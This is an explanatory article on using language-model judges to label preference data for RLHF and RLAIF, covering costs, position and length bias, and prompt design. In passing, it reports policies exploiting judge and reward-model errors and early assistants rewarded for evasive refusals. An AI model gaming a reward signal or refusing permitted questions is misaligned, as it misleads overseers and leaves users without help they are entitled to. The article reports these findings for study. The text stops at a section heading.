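# Using a language model as judge to label preference data: savings, inherited bias and loss of variety

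## What preference labels are and how a model came to supply them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of chat models collect these labels because the earlier stages of training do not establish what a good answer looks like. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word from a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers, which is enough to make it respond to a request instead of continuing the text. But somebody has to write those examples, and for tone or tact there is rarely one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field for statisticians.

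At first, paid annotators made all the comparisons. Since 2022, developers have also used a second language model, called the judge, to make them at a fraction of the price.

### One pair, followed through training

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up a preference pair.

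The label records which answer won but not why. Accuracy alone could explain the choice, since Zuma left office in 2018, but the winning answer is also longer and more hedged, and this one pair doesn't show which of these qualities mattered. Separating their effects takes many pairs in which accuracy, length and hedging don't always occur together.

In most projects both answers come from the model in training, known as the policy. The developer samples two or more answers to each prompt, obtains a label for each pair, and uses the labels to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula links its scores to the labels:

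P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and the model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would pick Ramaphosa. Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, so this label pushes the two scores further apart. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

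Next comes the policy. It produces answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The catch is that the reward model is only a rough copy of the annotators' taste. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would drift towards whatever scores well, including text that no annotator would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the one that came out of SFT:

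maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

In this objective, x is the prompt, y is the answer, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the policy's answers. If the policy now produces an answer 20 times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.5 the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 1.5 points.

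The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, and a smaller β makes this factor larger. A slight but consistent bias in the labels can therefore cause a large change in what the model writes.

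When people supply the labels, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of that answer and the starting model's, and puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then uses an ordinary classification loss, without reinforcement learning, to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

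### Why human labels run short

RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and some projects use far more. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness alone. If each comparison took two minutes, that would be about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A developer can divide the work among many people, but then has to recruit them and write instructions they will all interpret the same way. Annotators also differ in expertise, attention and values, so some of their labels will conflict.

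Labels also go out of date. In earlier work, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that its crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to sensitive questions, such as "I can't answer that". It then decided that the assistant should engage with such questions and explain its objections, and told the workers to prefer replies that did so. The existing labels still favoured evasion, however, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the reward models they had trained on those labels continued to reward it. One of their stated reasons for trying AI labels was to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changed.

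Preference labels are scarcest at the start of a project. For example, a team building an assistant for tenancy law may have ten thousand questions from users and be able to sample as many answers as it likes, but have no record of which answers are good. Having prompts and answers but few or no human labels is called a cold start. The team cannot fit a reward model or run DPO without labelled pairs, and annotators who know tenancy law are hard to find and expensive.

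### From annotators to written principles

Learning from human comparisons began in simulated environments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to pretrained language models. Annotators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written reference summaries, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the full sequence of human comparisons, reward model and policy training to summaries of Reddit posts, and the policy beat much larger models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) then extended the method from one task to a wide range of written instructions, producing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

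Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, used a model instead of human annotators to label preferences about harmlessness. Anthropic wrote 16 principles in plain language. One is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, most of them written by a model, and sampled two answers to each. The judge received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two answers, marked A and B. The probabilities it assigned to the two letters became the label. A label of this kind, such as 0.6 to 0.4, is called a soft label, and it preserves the difference between a clear preference and a close one.

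The phrase "without human labels" holds only for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues mixed the AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both. They had also used human feedback to train the helpful model they started from. People wrote the principles too, through a process the developers admit was fairly ad hoc.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found the new one less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. This result somewhat overstates the judge's advantage, because the crowdworkers had new instructions to mark down evasive answers, while the human labels were collected when such answers were still rewarded. The comparison therefore partly measures the change in instructions. With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you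 are valid, valued, and cared for", to their answers to most of the provocative prompts.

Bai and colleagues called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, turned it into a general method. They used an off-the-shelf Google model as the judge, with no constitution or self-revision, and applied the method to summaries and helpful dialogue as well as harmlessness. For summaries and helpful dialogue, human raters liked the resulting policy about as much as one trained on human labels. Combining human and AI labels gave no gain over human labels alone, though they thought that other ways of combining them might do better.

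### How developers combine human and AI labels now

Model reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several such combinations. The most detailed descriptions come from the chip maker NVIDIA, which publishes how it trains its Nemotron models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to act as a judge. The training data came from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset; votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors choose between two answers; and a synthetic safety dataset. The judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and ranks them. During training, its reward falls with each point of difference between its scores and the recorded ones.

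The judge then scores the policy's answers while the policy trains. Each training step uses 128 prompts with 16 answers each. Comparing every pair of answers would take 120 judgments per prompt, so the developers arrange the answers in a ring and compare only neighbours, which takes 16. Each answer appears first in one of its two comparisons and second in the other, to offset the judge's tendency to favour answers in a particular position. This still requires 2,048 comparisons per step, too many for any team of human annotators to keep up with.

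In outline this is still RLHF, in which comparisons train one model and its scores train another, and NVIDIA's developers call it that. But the scoring model is now a full language model that reasons in words and has habits from its own earlier training. Human feedback has become hard to distinguish from AI feedback. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA model, uses the same preference mix and the same kind of judge.

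In the later reports, more capable policies got better at exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, especially when the reward model was the smaller of the two. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) therefore uses a new judge, built on the Ultra model itself with more training data, that follows written principles when given them. After each round of training, the developers look for weaknesses in the policy and collect data that targets them. They can also change the principles without retraining the judge. The October report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), adds newly collected preference data. Its judge compares every answer with a fixed one from Google's open model Gemma 4 and averages the scores on separate criteria, whereas earlier versions used one overall score.

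The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, relies far less on people at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines two sorts of pairs for its DPO stage and reports that their benefits complement each other. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged 125,000 of the pairs, another 125,000 had no judge, and a further 10,000 cover conversations of several turns. For the pairs without a judge, the developers took one answer from a large Qwen model and one from a very small one, and counted the large model's answer as the better. No person chose between the answers in either of the two large groups.

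*PrivacyAlign* (2026), on AI agents that handle private information, involves people more directly in labeling. For each training prompt, several annotators compare two reference answers, mark where an answer leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and explain their choice. In one version of the method, a judge receives these notes when scoring new answers to the same prompt. The other version trains a reward model on all the notes, then uses it to score new answers without receiving the notes for their prompt.

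These recipes come from developers who publish them, so they are weak evidence of what the large closed laboratories do. They do show that judges have not entirely replaced human annotators. NVIDIA uses human preferences to train its judge, while the Allen Institute gets most of its preference pairs without any human choice.

### Labelling data and ranking models

Language models also judge finished models. A developer or leaderboard operator gives two chat models the same questions and asks a judge which answered better. The prompt may be identical to the one used for labelling, but errors have different consequences. If a judge overrates long answers on a leaderboard, some model ranks a few places too high, and anyone can rerun the comparison with a better judge. If the same judge labels training data, the policy learns to write long answers and keeps writing them after the judge is no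 longer in use. Training also leads the policy to find and exploit the judge's errors, since it learns to repeat any answer the judge overrates.

Using the same model to label the training data and evaluate the trained assistant hides inherited bias, because the score will go up whether the answers have improved or have only moved closer to the judge's preferences. Bai and colleagues used a model to label the harmlessness data, but ranked 24 snapshots of the trained assistants using more than 18,000 comparisons made by crowdworkers.

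A team starting with little or no preference data has the most to gain from using a model as judge, but it also has the fewest human labels to check the judge against. It has to decide which parts of the labelling it can hand over and find out what else the judge's labels bring into the data.

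## Estimating what AI labels save when there is no human data yet

At current prices, a judge can label 50,000 preference pairs for between $10 and $5,000, depending on the model and how much text it generates. Paying one person to label each pair costs around $50,000. The real saving is smaller because the team must still pay people to check the judge, and because some of the judge's errors stay in the data no matter how many labels the team buys.

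### The published estimates

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. They based the AI figure on OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, although the judge in their experiments was Google's PaLM 2. For each pair of Reddit summaries, the judge read about 830 tokens (word fragments, the unit of pricing) and wrote a 61-token explanation. At GPT-4's prices of 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written, one comparison cost 2.9 cents. They ran each comparison twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, to offset position bias (the judge's tendency to favor a summary because of its position), which brought the total to 5.7 cents. The human figure comes from the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about 11 cents per 50 words, applied to a Reddit post and its two summaries, which together averaged 304 words.

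The estimate leaves out annotator training, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge. It also assumes short texts, and both the judge and the annotator would need more time to compare two long answers to a legal question.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, reports a much wider gap. The researchers collected nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 possible pairs. GPT-3.5 labelled them for ¥0.32 per prompt, or ¥0.35 with a more careful procedure for some kinds of question. Human labels cost ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators on each. At that price, 36 pairs would cost ¥227, but the paper gives a total of about ¥150 and doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which total is right, human labels cost about 430 or 650 times as much as the ¥0.35 AI labels, compared with 11 times in the earlier estimate. The cheaper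 judge and the use of three annotators per pair explain at least part of the wider gap.

### Prices and pay in 2026

Both estimates use judge prices that are badly out of date. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. With the token counts from the Reddit summaries, judging a pair in both orders costs about $0.0002, roughly 250 times less than with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). The larger Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.009 per pair, and Claude Fable 5.2 $0.018. Customers who can wait for their results pay half.

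These figures still assume a 61-token explanation. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, a pair costs 4.7 cents on Opus 5.5 and 9.3 cents on Fable 5.2, which is more than GPT-4 cost in 2023. A team that always moves to the newest judge and lets it reason at length may pay no less than before.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a given score, and 32% a quarter two years later. The rate also varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving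 a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, but only about threefold on another, AIME 2024.

Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). None tests whether a model can tell which of two answers a person would prefer. A team can expect to pay less each year for a judge of a given general ability, but these figures don't measure how fast the price of a good preference label is falling.

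The cost of a human label depends mostly on who gives it. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports average pay of $31 an hour for people who train AI models, and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. At two minutes per comparison, a label costs $1.03 at the average rate and 40 to 83 cents at the simple-task rate, so the 2023 figure of 67 cents is still plausible for easy work. Pay also varies by location. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

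Dagens PS reports that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, advertises $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers. Some recruiters offer civil rights attorneys as much as $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Many workers receive less than the advertised rates, but those rates also leave out the recruiter's fee. The tenancy-law team might reasonably assume $100 an hour and ten minutes to compare two pieces of legal advice. Each label would then cost about $17, and 50,000 labels would cost about $833,000.

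### A budget for 50,000 pairs

The table compares human labels with a judge's labels plus an audit sample, a set of pairs that people label to measure the judge's errors. The 2023 column uses the prices from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The 2026 column assumes Opus 5.5 with short explanations and annotators who earn $31 an hour and take two minutes per pair.

| | 2023 prices | 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| One person labels every pair | $33,500 | $51,700 |
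| The judge labels every pair, in both orders | $3,000 | $450 |
| Three people each audit 1,000 pairs | $2,000 | $3,100 |
| Judge and audit together | $5,000 | $3,550 |

In 2023 the judge was the larger expense. Now the audit makes up nearly nine-tenths of the total, so there is little reason to economise on the judge. Switching from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 would save about $440, but the loss of accuracy could easily outweigh that saving. When Lee and colleagues used three sizes of PaLM 2 to label summaries, the largest agreed with human labels 78% of the time and the smallest 63%.

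The audit also means that a judge saves money only on larger projects. Three people reading 1,000 pairs produce 3,000 human labels, and a team that needs only that many might as well use people for all of them. The judge starts to save money at around 3,300 pairs in the 2023 column and 3,000 in the 2026 column. Engineers' time raises the threshold, since writing and testing the judge's instructions takes about as long for 1,000 pairs as for 50,000.

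For the tenancy-law team, an audit of the same size would cost $50,000. That is as much as labelling all the pairs at average pay, but only 6% of what the lawyers would charge to label them. Expert fields therefore offer the largest savings in dollars, but teams in those fields will also be the most tempted to skip the audit.

### What the cheap labels bought

Cheap labels are useful only if they improve the policy. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small PaLM 2 model on the same pairs, one with the judge's labels and one with the original human labels. For summaries and helpful dialogue, human raters compared each version with the SFT model it started from, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. For harmlessness, the raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless. Raters tend to like longer answers, so the researchers also estimated what each result would have been at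 equal length.

| | SFT model | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to the SFT model's | – | 71% | 73% |
| The same, at equal length | – | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to the SFT model's | – | 63% | 64% |
| The same, at equal length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless answers | 64% | 88% | 76% |
| The same, at equal length | 64% | 91% | 78% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between AI and human labels are not statistically significant. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. Length explains more than half of the improvement in summaries, and its share is about the same for both kinds of label. The 12-point lead on harmlessness is significant, but this measure ignores whether an answer is useful, so a policy that refused every request would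 score 100%.

The judge doesn't have to be larger than the policy. With a judge of the same size as the policy, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, and 59% at equal length, which matches the equal-length result with the large judge. Another version of the method has no reward model, and the judge scores each answer while the policy trains. For helpful dialogue, the researchers used the same model as judge and starting policy, and raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time. This version needs many more calls to the judge. The researchers' standard training run for summaries makes eight passes over about 117,000 Reddit posts, which would mean more than 900,000 scores, compared with 92,000 pairs that a judge labels once.

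A policy trained on both AI and human labels beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also suggest, but didn't test, training first on AI labels and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers. This approach would suit a cold start better.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" used human labels to choose the judge's instructions, so its experiments were not a true cold start. For each task, it tested several versions of the instructions on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples, which would cost $2,000 to $2,700 at 67 cents each. A team without labels would have to guess which version works best. On summaries, the best instructions raised agreement with people only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but this small gain seems to have mattered, since raters preferred the policy trained with the better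 instructions in 59% of direct comparisons.

### Imitating a strong model instead

A team that can afford a strong judge can also have the same model write answers and train the policy to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether AI labels work better than this imitation. They trained several open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, on questions from ShareGPT, a public set of chatbot conversations. In the usual recipe, a model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the questions, then went through DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the alternative, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all the questions, without preference training.

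Training on GPT-4's labels clearly improved on imitating GPT-3.5, raising the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most models. But simply imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and labelled the pairs, the labels added little or nothing. The same happened when Claude did both. Much of the apparent benefit of AI labels came from using a weaker model to write the examples than to judge the pairs.

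The same model labelled the pairs and scored the finished policies, which weakens the evaluation. Sharma and colleagues think this favours preference training, which optimises directly for that model's ratings. But it could also favour imitation, since GPT-4 was scoring policies that had learned to write like GPT-4. Human raters might have ranked the two methods differently.

They explain their result with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The strong model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Labels can only favour the better of the answers the policy already produces, few of which are very good, so imitating the strong model works better. If the policy sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, training on labels could make it better than the strong model. The choice of base model also matters. Llama 7B and Mistral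 7B performed about as well with preference pairs built from each other's answers as with pairs built from their own, and Mistral stayed more than 20 points ahead.

This affects how to read the summarization results in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The SFT model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. The training examples were weak, so imitating the large PaLM 2 model's summaries might have brought much of the same improvement, but Lee and colleagues didn't try it. Their results with judges no larger than the policy are harder to explain this way, because the judge had little or no size advantage to pass on.

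Having a model write an answer costs about as much as having it compare two, so price doesn't settle the choice between them. On Opus 5.5, a 500-token answer to a short question costs about 1 cent, and comparing two such answers in both orders, with a short explanation each time, costs about 1.2 cents. Sharma and colleagues note that comparing can cost more than answering when a model does it, because the model has to read both answers, whereas people usually find comparing easier. For that reason, they warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback.

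The tenancy-law team should therefore try imitation first if a much stronger model already gives good advice on tenancy law. Preference labels make more sense if the team's own model is already about as good as any it could imitate, or if the team can recognise the tone it wants but no available model writes that way.

### Random errors and consistent errors

The budget above treats a judge's label as equal to a person's. How much less it is worth depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose that a careful annotator would choose answer A with probability p, and that the judge makes the same choice but reverses it at random a fraction e of the time. The recorded label favours A with probability

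q = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the annotator is certain to choose A and e is 0.2, then q is 0.8. If the annotator has no preference, q stays at 0.5. A change in p moves q by only (1 − 2e) times as much, which weakens the signal in each label by that factor. For a close pair, with p near 0.5, the variance of the labels is about the same as it would be without errors. The information in a label depends on the squared signal divided by this variance, so a label of a close pair carries about (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a clean one.

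If the judge reverses 10% of labels, each label is worth 0.64 of a clean one, so a team needs about 1.6 times as many. It needs 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. If the judge reverses labels just as often when one answer is clearly better, the loss is larger for those pairs.

The large PaLM 2 judge disagreed with human labels on 22% of summaries. If all those disagreements were random reversals, it would take 3.2 of its labels to match one clean label, at a cost of 19 cents in 2023 prices, still well below 67 cents. This calculation is unfavorable to the judge because it counts every human mistake as the judge's error, and human annotators agreed with each other only 73% to 77% of the time on this dataset. For the smallest judge, with 37% disagreement, the figure is 15.5 labels. Even so, 92,000 pairs would be worth about 6,000 clean labels, which may help explain why such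 a poor judge still trained a good policy.

The extra labels have to come from new pairs, because some of the judge's errors evidently recur each time it sees the same pair. When Lee and colleagues had the large judge write 16 explanations for each comparison and averaged the verdicts, agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the writing. If the errors had been independent reversals, averaging would have raised agreement.

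Random reversals also shrink the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers. If annotators prefer one answer 80% of the time and the judge reverses 20% of the labels, the recorded preference is 68%, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The preferred answer still scores higher, though, and a developer can make up for the smaller gap by lowering the penalty weight β.

More labels do not reduce a consistent bias. Suppose people on average have no preference between the long and short answers in a set of pairs, but the judge chooses the long one 60% of the time. With 100 labels, the team would measure the judge's preference as 60%, give or take 10 points. With 50,000, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be 60% instead of the 50% expected from people.

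Training then amplifies the bias. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference is a gap of 0.41 points in favour of the long answer. A policy that started out writing long and short answers equally often would end up writing long ones 69% of the time with β at 0.5, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. If the judge had instead reversed 20% of the labels at random, the recorded preference on these pairs would have stayed at 50%, and training would not have changed how often the policy wrote long answers.

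The Tencent study shows how this can happen. GPT-3.5 labelled answers to 18,500 prompts, giving 666,000 pairs, for about ¥5,900. On problems with a right answer, it often gave higher scores to detailed and stylish answers than to correct ones. Human evaluators preferred the policy's answers more often after training, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. That is only 11 of the 240 test prompts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Li and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to answers becoming less correct and truthful.

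Labelling ten times as many pairs would have cost them another ¥53,000 and kept the same preference for style. Instead, they had the judge check answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against known solutions before comparing them. This added only ¥0.03 per prompt, but it requires having the solutions. For questions about tenancy law, the team would have to pay a lawyer to write them.

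## Producing labels by comparing, scoring and explaining answers

Suppose the tenancy-law team has chosen a judge and sampled two answers to each question. To label each pair, the team can ask the judge which answer is better. It can also ask the judge to score each answer separately, or to explain in writing what is good and bad about each one.

### From a prompt to a soft label

Lee and colleagues build a comparison prompt from four parts. Adapted to tenancy law, they might look like this:

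1. Instructions: "You are an expert in tenancy law. Read a tenant's question and two answers. Choose the answer that is legally correct and tells the tenant what to do next."
2. Examples (optional): a few other questions, each with two answers and a lawyer's verdict, in the same layout as the real pair.
3. The pair: the tenant's question, then the two answers, numbered 1 and 2.
4. The request for a verdict: "Preferred answer="

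Because the prompt breaks off where the verdict belongs, the judge's next token will almost always be "1" or "2". The team reads the log-probabilities of these two tokens, l₁ and l₂, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

P(answer 1 is better) = exp(l₁) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂))

Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The formula excludes the other tokens, so the soft label is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70 in favour of answer 1.

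A reward model can train on that number directly. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 0.70 corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two scores, and training moves the scores toward that gap. A plain label that marks answer 1 as better would keep pushing the scores further apart.

If the team wants the judge to reason first, it calls the judge twice. The first prompt ends with a request to explain which answer is better. The second repeats the first prompt, adds the judge's explanation and ends with "Preferred answer=". The team then reads the probabilities as before.

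If the prompt asks which response is worse, the label must be reversed before training. Lee and colleagues had to do this for harmlessness because they asked which response was more harmful. Some providers don't return token probabilities. The team can then sample the verdict several times and record how often each answer wins, but for a close pair, ten samples only give an estimate to within about 30 percentage points.

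### Running each pair in both orders

Suppose the label of 0.70 came from a prompt that showed answer A first, and the judge gives A only 0.40 when the order is reversed. Lee and colleagues average the two results, so the final label for A is 0.55.

The judge favoured whichever answer came first, by 0.70 to 0.30 when A was first and by 0.60 to 0.40 when B was first. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), let us separate the effect of position from the effect of the answers, assuming that position adds the same amount in both orders. The log-odds for A are 0.85 when it comes first and −0.41 when it comes second. Half the difference, 0.63, is the advantage of coming first, and half the sum, 0.22, is A's advantage over B. On this pair, position mattered almost three times as much as the answers. With a single order, the team would have recorded a fairly clear preference for A if A came first,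 or a slight preference for B if B came first.

The team should average the probabilities from the two orders before picking a winner. If it picked a winner in each order first, it would have one vote for A and one for B, and would no longer know that the preference for A was stronger. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two procedures using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with ties counted as half right. Averaging first raised the model's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench, two collections of answer pairs with human preferences.

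Position bias varies widely between judges, in both size and direction. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, while the smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split. They had predicted that three reasoning models would stay within 5 points of an even split, but two of them, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, were 8 and 9 points off. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts each time it repeated the test, so rerunning a prompt without swapping the order of the answers would not have exposed its bias.

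A judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off on MT-Bench, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) used it to compare summaries, its verdict depended on their order for 908 pairs. In 794 of those pairs it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first. Long answers can also make verdicts inconsistent. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 78.7% of pairs when the order was swapped.

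A judge that favors neither position overall can still give unreliable labels if it sees each pair in only one order. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 picked the first of two explanations 50.8% of the time, yet its verdict changed with the order on 15% of 1,619 pairs. It also strongly preferred longer explanations, and averaging over both orders doesn't correct that bias.

A large gap between the two orders is more worrying when one answer is clearly better than the other. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six small judges compared school texts that teachers had already rated. When GPT-5.4-mini judged how easy texts were to read, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant ones. Across all the judges, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking.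 For overall consistency the correlation was 0.56, which could be due to chance with so few judges. If two answers are about equally good, a gap is unsurprising, and an average near 0.5 is a reasonable label. If one answer gives the tenant a wrong deadline and the verdict still changes with the order, the team should look for a better prompt or judge.

### What reasoning, instructions and examples add

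Lee and colleagues tried several additions to a short instruction that asked only which answer was better. The detailed instructions for summaries defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human label.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
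| Short instruction, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Short instruction, with two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |

Adding reasoning to the short instruction raised agreement with human annotators by a little over a percentage point on every task. Examples helped only on harmlessness, and adding eight of them to the detailed instructions cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. The figures for summaries also overstate agreement, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the human annotator had been confident.

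Later work is less favourable to reasoning. When Wang and colleagues had judges score answers and took the average of each score distribution, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. One likely cause is that, after writing an argument for one answer, a judge puts nearly all its probability on that answer. When GPT-4o compared RewardBench pairs, asking for reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of its verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002. A label of 0.99 after reasoning is therefore poor evidence that one answer is much better. Reasoning did help small models when they compared answers directly. Llama-3.1-8B was right 74.2% of the time with reasoning and 68.6% without.

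Those judges wrote only brief explanations. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer directly or reason at length first. Long reasoning helped most on mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. On three datasets, it used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens as answering directly. They also trained a small model to decide which pairs needed reasoning. On pairs similar to its training data, this was as accurate as reasoning about every pair and took roughly half the computation. The tenancy-law team might likewise use long reasoning when an answer depends on dates or sums of money, but not when the two answers differ only in tone.

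Detailed instructions have grown into rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge checks separately, such as whether the answer states the correct notice period. Judges can be quite reliable on such narrow questions. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an open model from OpenAI and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no items, although the annotators were two of the paper's authors. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a model write new criteria for each pair of answers, based on how they differ.

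Choosing the right criteria is harder. Amazon's *PReMISE* (2026) used human preferences to select rubrics, and the judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without human labels, judges agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not improve. A team that has no human labels yet can easily mistake agreement between judges for progress.

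### Unbalanced examples

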